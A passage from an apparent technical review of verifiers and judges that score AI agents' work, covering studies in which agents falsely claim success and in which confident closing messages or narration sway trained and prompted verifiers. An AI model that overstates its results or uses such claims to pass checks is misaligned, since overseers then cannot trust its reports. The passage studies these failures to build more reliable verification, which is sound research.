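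A real verifier would combine the agent's claim with other evidence. If the two are independent, a claim of success multiplies the odds of success by about 1.6 (0.95/0.60), and the absence of a claim multiplies them by 0.125 (0.05/0.40). If an agent always claims success, the factor of 1.6 applies to every attempt, which worsens the verifier's calibration but doesn't change how it ranks the attempts.

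Selection gets worse when some attempts end with a claim and others don't, for reasons unrelated to the result. An agent might fix the bug and then write, "I could not run the full test suite." Compared with a confident attempt at the same task, this attempt starts at a disadvantage of about 13 to 1 (1.6 divided by 0.125), which the other evidence has to overcome.

The problem is also worse when the work is hard to judge, because the agent's claims then have the most influence on the verifier. If the verifier can already predict from the patch that "2h" will crash, the closing message adds no information and can't lower the loss further.

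Correcting the false claims in a training corpus would make this worse. In the example, every attempt that ended with a claim would then be a success, so a verifier that looked only for a claim could cut its average loss from 0.60 to about 0.10. A similar correction of command-by-command predictions, as in ANTE, does give an agent better examples to imitate.

### How well claims and self-tests predict results

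Real agents' claims tend to be weaker evidence than those in the invented example. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested coding agents that keep building on their own code. The agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of those that failed. In another 26% of failed steps, the agent listed specific failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway.

AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in apps for e-mail, payments and shopping, gives a cleaner comparison because the agent's claim is a database field that reads either "success" or "fail". *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* covers four agent designs. Two of them wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", so their claims can't be used to tell whether a task succeeded.

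The other two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times and "fail" 454 times. Of the 2,014 claims of success, 1,425 were false and 589 were true. The counts also imply that all 454 reports of failure were correct. For these two designs, a claim of success raises the chance of success only from 24% to 29%, while a report of failure lowers it to 0%.

The table shows how each kind of claim would change a 50% chance of success. The AppWorld figures leave out attempts that wrote no status.

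| Source of claims | Successes with a claim | Failures with a claim | Chance after a claim | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 60% | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| *Multi-step SWE* | 73% | 52% | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| AppWorld, designs that can report failure | 100% | 76% | 0.57 | 0 |
| AppWorld, designs that never report failure | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | – |

Agents also differ greatly in how often they make false claims. On tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that 13% of GPT-5.2's failures ended in a false claim of success, compared with 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The exact shares are uncertain because the study identified false claims by searching closing messages for certain phrases.

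If 95% of each agent's successes ended with a claim of success, such a claim would raise the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.88 for GPT-5.2, but only to 0.55 for the Qwen model. A verifier that learned the relationship for GPT-5.2 would badly overrate the Qwen model's failures.

Agents seem to rarely take a shortcut and then report the job as done. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) put 14 agent configurations into small code repositories, each containing a shortcut that looked like a finished job, and most configurations never did this in 12 runs. The false claims in the other studies may therefore come mainly from agents that missed an error. These errors are harder for a verifier to catch, because a trajectory with an unnoticed error can look just like a successful one.

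In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code the agent had left after the previous one. The agents completed between 66% and 84% of the requests, depending on the model. They tended to submit their work once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake. When models reviewed finished code without knowing who wrote it, their verdicts were right only 53% of the time.

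The agent decides what its self-tests check, which limits their value as evidence, even though a passing test is an observation and should be better evidence than a claim. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark where coding agents add to a feature in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended on a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. When *FeatureArc* compared attempts at the same stage of the same task, the hidden tests passed in 52.9% of those that ended on a passing self-test and 47.9% of those that ended on a failing one, so the self-test result hardly distinguished attempts that passed the hidden tests from attempts that failed them.

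*Multi-step SWE* describes one attempt by Claude Fable 5.1 to build a layout engine for web pages. The engine passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only two public tests covered such elements, compared with 22 hidden ones. When an agent writes the tests itself, it bases them on its own reading of the specification, so they tend to pass even when that reading is wrong.

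A verifier that ignored all of the agent's claims and relied on the printed results could still approve a lot of faulty work. When those results only weakly predict the outcome, the verifier can also lower its training loss more by using the claims.

### Removing parts of a trained verifier's input

Jain and colleagues trained their R2E-Gym verifier with and without parts of its input to test which parts it used. The verifier was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered YES or NO. They trained it on 5,700 trajectories, half of which were successes and some of which came from the agent it would later judge. That agent solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt and 64.4% at least once in 26 attempts.

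| Verifier's input | Accuracy | Best@26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch alone | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The thoughts are the text the agent writes around its commands. The middle row's label in the paper, "Traj. - Thoughts", means the trajectory minus the thoughts, so this verifier still received the commands and their output.

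Jain and colleagues conclude that such verifiers rely heavily on features of the trajectory such as the agent's thoughts. The accuracy column supports this, because removing the thoughts accounts for about 3 of the 3.8 points that separate the full input from the patch alone. In the selection column, however, removing the thoughts had a smaller effect than then removing the commands and output. Without the thoughts, the verifier picked a correct attempt on seven fewer tasks, and removing the commands and output as well lowered the number by another 19.

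The two columns may differ because an agent's thoughts can show that it finds a task hard, which raises pooled accuracy but doesn't help the verifier choose between attempts at that task. A gap of seven tasks could also be due to chance.

Neither column shows that claims cause errors. Besides claims of success, the thoughts contain explanations of the bug, doubts about the fix and admissions of failure. The rest of the trajectory contains test results and error messages. A verifier that does better with all this material may be using good evidence.

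Removing the thoughts made both measures slightly worse. They should have improved if the claims in the thoughts had misled the verifier more than the rest of the thoughts helped it. The decline fits the invented example, where a claim helps as long as the verifier judges an agent like the one it learned from. The experiment did not include an agent with less reliable claims, where the harm should appear.

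Some of the agent's claims may also have remained after the removal. In one attempt that Jain and colleagues reproduce, the command that submits the work has a summary field, and the agent's entry begins with "Fixed". If the experiment removed only the thoughts, the verifier could still read that summary.

### A failed attempt that the verifier approved

Jain and colleagues use the same attempt as their main example of a case where the agent's claims may have misled the verifier. The task comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and concerns a function that checks a type of mapping between groups. The agent found that the code called an `inverse()` method that permutations do not have, and replaced the call with a power of −1. The patch was wrong, but the verifier answered YES.

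Jain and colleagues measured the verifier's attention to find out which text it had drawn on. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to a language model's processing of the current one. The researchers took the weights from when the verifier produced its answer and averaged them within a window that they slid along the trajectory.

The two windows with the highest averages both contained the agent's own summaries. One listed achievements, including reproducing the issue, implementing a fix and handling edge cases. The other began, "Great! The fix works."

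A longer version of the analysis shows the top four windows, one of which contains output from the environment. The agent had run its reproduction script, which printed "SUCCESS" for two groups. So the verifier also attended to a real observation, but not an independent one, because agents in this scaffold write their own reproduction scripts. The agent had probably chosen both the cases to try and the word to print.

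High attention to a passage is weak evidence that it caused the verdict. The weights show where the model took information from, but not whether that information pushed the answer towards YES or NO. A verifier could attend closely to a claim to check it against the patch. Summaries also come near the end of the trajectory and condense it, so they might attract attention in any attempt. Jain and colleagues do not report the same measurement for attempts that the verifier judged correctly.

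A more direct test would be to delete "Great! The fix works" from the trajectory and see whether the verifier's answer changed. Jain and colleagues did not report such a test, though they cited the example as one reason to combine the verifier with generated tests.

### What prompted judges miss

Researchers have run more direct tests on prompted judges, general-purpose language models given instructions but not trained on labelled trajectories. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-service desk where a fixed script handles every case correctly. A program then made one change to a correct run, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, and replayed the run so that all the output was real. This gave 300 faulty runs, covering six types of fault, plus 100 clean ones.

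Four of the fault types leave the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that received only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. The judge could not have detected the faults, because its input was identical to that of the clean run, so these rates are not evidence of partial success.

Mohammadi exposed the illusion by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

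$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their clean originals flagged}$$

For these four fault types, $\Delta$ was zero. The judge flagged some kinds of reply more often than others, whether or not they contained a fault. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, so faults placed in such refunds appeared easy to detect. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software for running the model, the apparent detection rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and $\Delta$ was still zero.

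The same model did much better when given every step and told to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. A follow-up experiment separated the effect of the input from that of the instructions. The table shows $\Delta$ for the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged.

| Judge's input | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
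| Request and reply | 0 | About 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

A judge with access to the evidence used more of it when instructed to check. This matters for trained verifiers too, because their training data always pair the evidence with an answer, but training doesn't necessarily reward them for checking each step.

The perfect result does not extend to false claims in the reply. In another 50 runs, the agent handled the case correctly, but the program added an invented promise or assertion to its reply. The step-checking judge flagged only nine of these runs. It caught an invented apology with a voucher in all eight runs that included it, but caught the other three invented sentences in only one of 42 runs. One of those three was "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order," although no step involved a subscription. The judge checked all six steps, found each of them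 correct and approved the run.

Naturally occurring faults were also harder to detect. When a Qwen model handled 60 cases itself, a rule-based checker found faults in 13, and the step-checking judge flagged only six of those. In each of the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that read as if the case were resolved. The sample is small and the same model acted as both agent and judge, but a judge relying on claim-style signals would make this kind of error.

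*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found a similar pattern on tau2-bench. Three judges scored failed attempts that claimed success as more complete than failed attempts that admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the right answer was the same for both groups. The two groups are different attempts, and those that claimed success may also have got further with the task, which could explain part of the gap. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that prompted judges' verdicts can change when only the agent's narration changes, which supports the interpretation that claiming success itself raised the scores.

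Hiding the closing message helped only a little. On attempts that were either true successes or false claims of success, it raised the AUC of four of the five judges tested on tau2-bench and lowered that of the fifth. The best AUC was still only 0.64, so even without the closing message, the judges could not reliably tell whether the agent had done what the customer asked.

Another approach is to check the account itself. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a prompted system that picks out the claims in a coding agent's report and compares each one with the record of the work. Its instructions draw on a study of 339 unfaithful claims that agents later admitted to. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated the success of the task.

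FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports) of 93.06% on 419 real reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was simply asked to find any unfaithful claims. But a report can be accurate even when the patch it accompanies is faulty.

None of these results transfers directly to a verifier trained on execution labels. Such a verifier has seen many attempts in which the agent claimed success but failed, which could teach it to discount claims. But if claims of success predict actual success in its training data, it could instead learn to rely on them more than a prompted judge does.

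### Hiding the account from the verifier

A verifier that never receives the agent's account can't be misled by it. Citing Jain and colleagues' finding about agent thoughts, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, compared only methods that scored the final patch without reading the trajectory. But these were mostly prompted judges, and they did not test the same judges with the trajectory included, so their results don't show whether hiding it helped.

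In R2E-Gym, hiding the whole trajectory lost 26 tasks, which is a lot to lose to remove the agent's claims. It also removes the test output and the agent's search through the code. The patch can still contain claims, since the agent can add the comment "handles all duration formats" next to code that doesn't.

Removing only the closing message may take less work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* trained small text classifiers to tell false claims of success from real successes, using labelled tau2-bench attempts. These classifiers count words and word pairs, so they are far simpler than a fine-tuned language model.

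| Text used for training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | 0.932 |
| Closing message only | 0.934 |
| Everything except the closing message | 0.924 |

Removing the closing message lowered the score by less than 0.01, so almost all the predictive information was also available elsewhere. The high score for the closing message alone is less informative, because failures entered this dataset only if their closing message matched a list of success phrases, while real successes did not have to match. The classifier could therefore partly learn the selection rule.

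The same tasks could also appear in both the training and test data. When the researchers kept the tasks separate, the AUC of the classifier trained on closing messages fell to between 0.83 and 0.85. They do not report this test for the version without the closing message, so task difficulty may account for some of its AUC of 0.924.

In a small further test, they rewrote the closing messages of failed attempts to sound confident, which changed some verdicts from both the classifiers and the prompted judges. Such a change can be correct for a classifier that looks for false claims, because the rewritten message is a false claim, so the result is hard to apply to a verifier that predicts success.

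### A paired test for trained verifiers

A decisive test would change the work and the agent's account of it separately. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a verifier trained on execution labels. It could change the work by pairing each faulty run with its clean original, as Mohammadi does, and change the account by rewriting the agent's comments.

Researchers could start with successful attempts at tasks the verifier has not seen. They would make a faulty copy of each attempt by changing the patch so that at least one hidden test fails. They would then rerun the agent's commands on the changed code, so all the output is real, and run the harness again to confirm the label. Finally, they would pair each faulty copy with two accounts of the work, one that claims success and one that describes the same changes without saying whether they work.

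The duration example suits this design. The correct patch handles "2h", and its faulty twin is the patch that the agent actually submitted. The agent's one test call prints `90` with either patch, so the only evidence that separates the twins is in the code. Suppose a verifier gives the four versions these scores:

| | Claims success | Neutral account |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patch | 0.90 | 0.75 |
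| Faulty patch | 0.75 | 0.50 |

These scores correspond to odds of 9, 3, 3 and 1. Correcting the patch triples the odds, and so does confidently claiming success, so a faulty patch with a claim gets the same score as a correct patch without one. A verifier that judged only the work would give equal scores across each row, while one that judged only the account would give equal scores down each column.

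Over many attempts, two averages summarise the result. Let $s(w, a)$ be the score for work $w$ with account $a$, and let $\text{logit}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$, the logarithm of the odds. Then

$$W = \text{mean}\bigl[\text{logit}\,s(\text{correct}, a) - \text{logit}\,s(\text{faulty}, a)\bigr]$$

$$C = \text{mean}\bigl[\text{logit}\,s(w, \text{claim}) - \text{logit}\,s(w, \text{neutral})\bigr]$$

$W$ measures the effect of the work with the account held fixed, and $C$ measures the effect of the claim with the work held fixed. In the example both are $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

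The test needs a control for the rewriting itself. Text from another model may change the verifier's score because its style is unusual, whether or not it contains a claim. A third account that rewords the original without adding or removing any claim would measure that effect. All the accounts should also be about the same length and appear at about the same point in the trajectory.

Artificial faults may be easier or harder to detect than an agent's own mistakes, so researchers should also use natural pairs, each with a success and a failure by the same agent on the same task. They could give the failure a confident account and the success a neutral one, then count how often this reverses the verifier's ranking.

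A few hundred pairs would be enough to detect a moderate effect. Suppose that adding a claim to 500 failed attempts changes 25 verdicts from NO to YES and 10 from YES to NO, a difference of 15. If the claim had no effect, the 35 changes would split about evenly, and the two counts would typically differ by only about six (the square root of 35).

A positive $C$ would show that the verifier uses the agent's claims. This isn't necessarily harmful, because claims by the agent it was trained on can be real evidence of whether the work is correct. To measure harm, the verifier would have to choose among attempts by a different agent whose claims vary from attempt to attempt but have little to do with the results. It would choose once with the original accounts and once with neutral ones. If it made more correct choices with the neutral accounts, the claims were causing errors.

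Researchers could then test a remedy by training one verifier on the original trajectories and another on copies in which each attempt gets a confident or neutral account at random, regardless of its label. In the copies, confident claims are equally common among successes and failures, so the verifier can't use them to lower the loss. Unlike the removals in R2E-Gym, this would keep the commands, the output and the agent's explanations of the bug. Each verifier would need several training runs.

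If the second verifier chose equally well for the original agent and better for the agent with unreliable claims, the first had been relying on claims it didn't need. If the second verifier did worse for the original agent, the claims had contained information that it could not get from the rest of the trajectory, and the developer would have to weigh that loss against any gain on other agents.

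## Comparisons with verifiers that gather their own evidence

A verifier that only reads the trajectory has just the output of the agent's own commands, which in the duration example is a single call that prints `90`. A verifier could instead run the code on "2h" itself, or read the code and work out what happens. Several teams have built verifiers that do one of these, and most of them hide the agent's comments from the model that gives the score.

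### R2E-Gym's hybrid of reading and testing

Jain and colleagues tried a reading verifier and a testing agent on the same 26 attempts per task, then combined them. The reading verifier is the YES/NO model that did slightly worse without the coding agent's thoughts, and it was trained on execution labels. The testing agent is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that explores the project, studies its existing tests and writes a script of ten new ones. They trained it on 2,203 almost unfiltered examples of Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing tests, not on execution labels.

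A patch's test score is the number of generated tests it passes. To get any test score above zero, it must also do at least as well as every other candidate on the project's existing regression tests. The hybrid score for attempt $k$ is

$$s_k^{H} = \text{Top}_n(s_k^{EF}) + s_k^{EB}$$

where $s_k^{EF}$ is the reading verifier's score and $s_k^{EB}$ is the test score. $\text{Top}_n$ leaves the $n$ highest reading scores unchanged and replaces the others with minus infinity, which rules those attempts out. The regression comparison then covers only the attempts that remain.

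Test scores are whole numbers, while reading scores lie between 0 and 1. The test score therefore determines the ranking of the remaining attempts, and the reading score only breaks ties. The table shows four invented attempts at the duration bug, with $n = 3$. None of the ten generated tests covers a whole number of hours, and one of them is faulty.

| Attempt | Reading score | Test score | Hybrid score |
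|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, fails the faulty test | 0.7 | 9 | 9.7 |
| B: crashes on "2h", fails the faulty test | 0.6 | 9 | 9.6 |
| C: breaks "45m", which a regression test covers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D: crashes on "2h", passes the faulty test | 0.1 | 10 | −∞ |

Tests alone would pick D. The reading verifier removes D and then separates A from B, which the tests can't tell apart.

On SWE-bench Verified, Jain and colleagues reported a score of 34.4% for a single attempt and 64.4% for perfect selection among attempts. Selection by tests alone reached 43.7% and selection by reading alone 42.8%, each about 30% of the possible gain. The hybrid of the two reached 51.0%, or 55% of the possible gain.

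| Selection method | Best@26 |
|---|---|
| Reading alone | 42.8% |
| Generated and regression tests alone | 43.7% |
| Reading and regression tests | 47.4% |
| Hybrid, with tests from a simpler generator that doesn't explore the project | 48.8% |
| Hybrid, without the cut to the top $n$ | 49.8% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% |

More than half of the hybrid's gain over reading alone comes from the project's existing regression tests, which anyone with a working environment can run without training a test writer. The generated tests add another 3.6 points, or 18 tasks. Keeping only the top $n$ adds just six tasks, which could be chance.

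### Why generated tests separate so few patches

For most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests separated right patches from wrong ones. Many passed on the buggy code, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Many others failed even on the reference fix, mainly because of errors in the tests. Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if a wrong patch passes it and every correct patch fails it. Toxic tests are rare overall, but they make up as much as 10% of the tests for a small share of problems.

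The 20% figure counts a test as separating the patches only if the best result among the wrong patches differs from the best result among the correct ones. A test that eliminates 11 of 12 wrong patches doesn't count if the twelfth passes along with a correct one. The figure therefore understates how well tests narrow down the candidates, but it does reflect the difficulty of choosing one winner, because a single remaining wrong patch can tie with the correct one.

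One remedy is to run the test writer more often. With 16 attempted fixes per task, the hybrid reached 47.6%. Five more attempts raised this to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test writer instead raised it to 49.3% and usually cost less.

Using a stronger model to write the tests doesn't guarantee good selection. When Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write them, selection among a Qwen3-32B agent's 16 attempts reached 33.6%, compared with 37.1% when GPT-5 selected by reading only the issue and each patch.

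### Training the test writer on execution labels

Execution labels can also train a model to write better tests. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) splits bug fixing between two agents built on the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. A Test agent reads the issue and the buggy code and writes a test. A separate program accepts the test only if it runs properly and fails on the buggy code, then locks it against changes. A Repair agent writes a patch, receives the test result and can revise the patch up to five times.

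The split matters because an agent's tests can contain the same mistakes as its patch, and having the same agent write more tests may not help.

During reinforcement learning, the Test agent's reward depends on the results of running its test on the buggy code, the reference fix and up to eight earlier patches with execution labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct patches that pass the test and the share of wrong patches that fail it.

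| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test | −0.2 |
| Test doesn't fail cleanly on the buggy code, or doesn't pass on the reference fix | 0 |
| Right on both, balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Right on both, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Right on both, balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

Suppose the duration bug has four earlier patches, of which two are correct, one is empty, and one is the patch that crashes on "2h". A test that checks only "1h30m" passes both correct patches and fails the empty one, but also passes the one that crashes. Its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, so the reward is 0.2. Adding a check for "2h" raises the reward to 1.0. The Test agent therefore learns from the labels to look for mistakes that agents actually make.

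The test failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix in 22.2% of tasks before training and 62.2% after. The next table shows how training affected the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Repair agent | Source of tests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 61.2% |
| Untrained | Untrained Test agent | 57.3% |
| Untrained | GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% |
| Trained | None | 68.3% |
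| Trained | Trained Test agent | 72.6% |

Using poor tests gave worse results than using no tests. Of the 11.4-point total gain, 7.1 points came from training the Repair agent and 4.3 from adding the trained Test agent's tests. Adding these tests also required extra computation to write them and revise patches. Tao and colleagues did not compare the full system with one that uses the same amount of computation differently, such as by choosing among more attempts.

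### Verifiers written as programs

The same idea applies beyond unit tests. For example, a model can judge a customer-service agent by writing a program that compares the database before and after the conversation.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 19 models write such programs without special training. Each model gets the instruction and environment that an agent would get and writes a program that returns PASS or FAIL. The researchers then run the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions across 222 tasks. The solutions' labels come from the source benchmarks' own verifiers, after an audit that removed 45 of the original 267 tasks. The labels are used only to score the programs.

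Every model's programs rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. The best model overall, GPT-6-astra, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. The 19 models accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. On coding tasks, the models accepted only 40.2% of valid solutions on average.

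In four sets of programs by GPT-6-astra, more than 93% of the false rejections came from the roughly one-third of programs that rejected every solution to their task. One such program judged credit card applications and allowed only a fixed list of operations. The list omitted a harmless query about past disputes, even though the task permits that query. All nine valid solutions used it, so the program rejected them all.

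The models' own checks didn't catch such errors. In the cases Yin and colleagues examined, the models either tested only solutions that the faulty condition already allowed, or submitted the program without ever getting it to accept a correct solution. *ExecCritic* describes the same problem with patches, but here it occurs in the verifier.

A program that rejects everything does more harm in some uses than others. When a user is choosing among attempts, the program gives them all the same score, so it doesn't help but also doesn't favour a wrong attempt. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, equal rewards produce no update. The program does the most harm in filtering, where it discards every good example for that task.

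A verifier that reads trajectories can err in the opposite direction. Hu and Chong trained one that recognised 85% of successes but only 64% of failures. The test sets differ, since many of the invalid solutions in *VerifierBench* were constructed deliberately, while the failures Hu and Chong used came from a real agent. Still, opposite errors would help explain why the R2E-Gym hybrid beats both of the verifiers it combines.

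Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried to improve the programs by changing the scaffold around the model. They added a list of the evidence the program will receive, a searchable library of 19,603 domain rules (used only when the evidence includes the agent's messages), and nine short principles for writing checks. Two of these principles are that a correct solution must pass even if its form differs from the expected one, and that an attempt which only claims success must fail.

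They measured agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and counted a missing verdict as an error. The table compares Veritas with seven ordinary scaffolds. The model GLM-5.2 wrote the programs in all of them.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best ordinary scaffold | Worst ordinary scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | 0.787 | 0.726 | 0.164 |
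| SWE-bench Verified | 0.720 | 0.693 | 0.396 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.465 | 0.387 | −0.043 |
| TB-Science | 0.548 | 0.474 | −0.201 |

Veritas ranks first on all four benchmarks, though narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. Each figure comes from one run. With GPT-5.6-sol as the model, OpenAI's scaffold did better on all three benchmarks that allowed a comparison. Most of the attempts the programs judged were artificial, such as a reference solution with one line removed, and Zhang and colleagues note that real attempts may be harder to judge.

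Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on execution labels, but they used the labels to tune the scaffold. They considered 32 proposed edits and kept those that improved agreement with the official verdicts. Only two of the edits they kept affect the results above. They did not use the two terminal benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, for tuning.

Excessive strictness remained the main fault. On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas programs accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Without the writing principles, more information made this worse. On tau2-bench, removing the principles lowered kappa from 0.787 to 0.250, below the 0.563 of the ordinary scaffold that Veritas extends, because the model added checks that rejected correct work. Three researchers worked on both *Veritas* and *VerifierBench*, so their findings of excessive strictness are not fully independent, but R2E-Gym also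 has many tests that fail on the reference fix, which suggests the same problem.

### Inspecting the code without running it

Running a check requires a working environment for the project. *Dockerless*, published in June 2026, avoids this by searching the code without running it. Its verifier is a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that receives the issue, the candidate patch and a reference patch known to be correct. It works in three steps:

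1. From the issue and the reference patch, the model writes two to four questions. They ask where the fix belongs, how the code should behave, which tests would confirm it and what else might break.
2. For each question, a sub-agent (another copy of the same model) searches the repository with read-only commands and returns an answer with file names and line numbers.
3. The model reads the issue, both patches and the answers, then outputs 1 or 0. The score compares the probabilities of the two outputs, as in a YES/NO verifier.

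For the duration bug, one question might be which formats the rest of the project passes to `minutes`. If a sub-agent found a call with "2h", the final step would have a reason to try that input on the patch.

The sub-agents' prompts contain the issue, the reference patch and one question, but not the candidate patch. The sub-agents therefore gather evidence about the task, and the verifier checks the candidate for faults only in the final step. This limits what the search can find, but one set of answers could be reused for several candidates.

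The training data cover about 3,700 issues whose candidate patches have execution labels. A stronger model, GLM-5, worked through all three steps, and the researchers kept only the records where its verdict matched the label. They then trained the smaller model to reproduce the questions, searches, answers and verdicts. The filter can let through faulty reasoning that reached the right verdict.

The researchers tested the verifier on 776 attempts, half of them successful, and compared it with prompted judges and earlier trained verifiers. AUCs are in percent, so random guessing gives 50.

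| Verifier | Kind | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | Trained, searches the code | 81.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompted judge | 75.9 | 59.5 |
| GLM-5 | Prompted judge | 73.2 | 62.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Prompted judge | 70.7 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompted judge | 69.4 | 58.5 |
| DeepSWE Verifier | Trained | 66.7 | 62.9 |
| R2E-Gym verifier | Trained | 64.3 | 55.1 |
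| SWE-Gym verifier | Trained | 61.0 | 53.7 |
| OpenHands Critic | Trained | 48.6 | 52.2 |

The lead of 14.3 points over the best earlier trained verifier is hard to interpret because *Dockerless* does not state whether the trained baselines received the reference patch, and the R2E-Gym and SWE-Gym verifiers were trained to judge without one. The SWE-Gym verifier had an AUC of about 78 in Shum and colleagues' tests, so its 61.0 in *Dockerless* reflects a harder test set or a poor match with its training.

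The prompted judges did receive the reference patch, so they are a fairer comparison. But they were prompted to answer only 0 or 1, whereas Dockerless gives a graded score, which usually has a higher AUC. If Dockerless's scores for successes and failures followed two normal curves of equal width, reducing each score to a yes or no would lower its AUC from 81.0 to about 73, level with GLM-5 and slightly behind GPT-5.4. The graded score is still an advantage for ranking attempts or rewarding an agent.

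Searching the code also explains little of the result. The AUC on SWE-bench Verified was 78.3 with no questions, 81.0 with four, and 80.3 with eight. An AUC near 80 on 500 attempts has a standard error of about two points, so the gain from four questions is uncertain.

The main limitation of the verifier in *Dockerless* is that it needs a reference patch, and no experiment in the paper removes it. Like the model in *SWE-World*, the verifier therefore can't judge a fix for a new bug. The method suits training, where tasks made from past pull requests come with the human fix but often lack a working environment.

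The results are good for that purpose. The researchers collected 16,000 attempts without project environments, trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to imitate the 4,000 that Dockerless scored highest, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
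| Imitation, all 16,000 attempts | 58.8% | 41.3% | 31.9% |
| Imitation, 4,000 at random | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| Imitation, 4,000 chosen by Dockerless | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Imitation, 4,000 from full environments | 60.0% | 48.3% | 33.9% |
| Then RL, DeepSWE Verifier as reward | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Then RL, Dockerless as reward | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Then RL, real tests as reward | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

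All three reinforcement learning runs start from the agent that imitated Dockerless's choices. Choosing the examples made a clear difference on Multilingual and Pro, but on SWE-bench Verified the resulting agent differed from the untrained model by only five tasks. The agent trained with Dockerless as the reward came within 1.3 points of the agent trained with real tests on every benchmark. The agent in the real-test run also had working environments during its attempts, so the reward wasn't the only difference between the two runs. Reinforcement learning lasted only 50 steps, which gave the agent little time to discover patches that the verifier overrates.

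Full environments kept a large advantage in some languages. At the imitation stage, agents trained on attempts from full environments solved 13.3 percentage points more of the C tasks and 7.0 percentage points more of the Rust tasks. The researchers suspect that compiler messages explain the advantage.

Raghavendra and colleagues have Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the repository, without a reference patch, and write a checklist of weighted items for the issue. GPT-5 then grades each candidate patch against the checklist. When choosing among 16 attempts, this method reached 40.6% for the Qwen3-32B agent and 54.2% for a stronger Qwen agent, compared with 37.1% and 50.2% for GPT-5 without a checklist. Writing the checklist from the issue alone lowered the method's results by 4.0 points for the first agent and 1.4 for the second.

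They also compared two ways of training Qwen3-32B as a verifier. One version learned to write checklists from 2,000 of Sonnet's examples, and the other learned to answer YES or NO from 4,696 patches with execution labels. The checklist writer was substantially better at selecting patches. Execution labels alone may therefore be a poor training signal, but the labelled set was also in the size range where Shum and colleagues found verifiers unreliable.

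### Cost against accuracy

Exploring the repository accounts for most of the cost of these methods, and one exploration can be reused for every attempt at a task. Raghavendra and colleagues measured the average cost per task when Sonnet explored the repository. The third method in their comparison has Sonnet write its own fix and ranks the candidate fixes by their similarity to it.

| What the model writes | Writing it | Total with 16 attempts | Best@16, Qwen3-32B agent |
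|---|---|---|---|
| Its own fix | $0.640 | $0.736 | 36.6% |
| Tests | $0.499 | $0.515 | 33.6% |
| Checklist | $0.245 | $0.293 | 40.6% |

The checklist was the cheapest and the most accurate. These costs don't include building a project's environment. The benchmark supplies that environment, and only the tests need it to score a patch.

In reinforcement learning, the agent's work takes most of the time. In the *Dockerless* experiments, an attempt took 2,308 seconds on average, and scoring it with Dockerless took about 180 more, or 7.2% of the total. A slower verifier is therefore acceptable if it gives better rewards. When an environment already exists, running the project's regression tests is probably the best first step, since it improved the R2E-Gym reader's result by 4.6 points without any new model.

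### Independent evidence and the agent's claims

The systems differ in how they use execution labels and in whether the agent's own words reach the verifier.

| System | Use of execution labels | Agent's words in the input |
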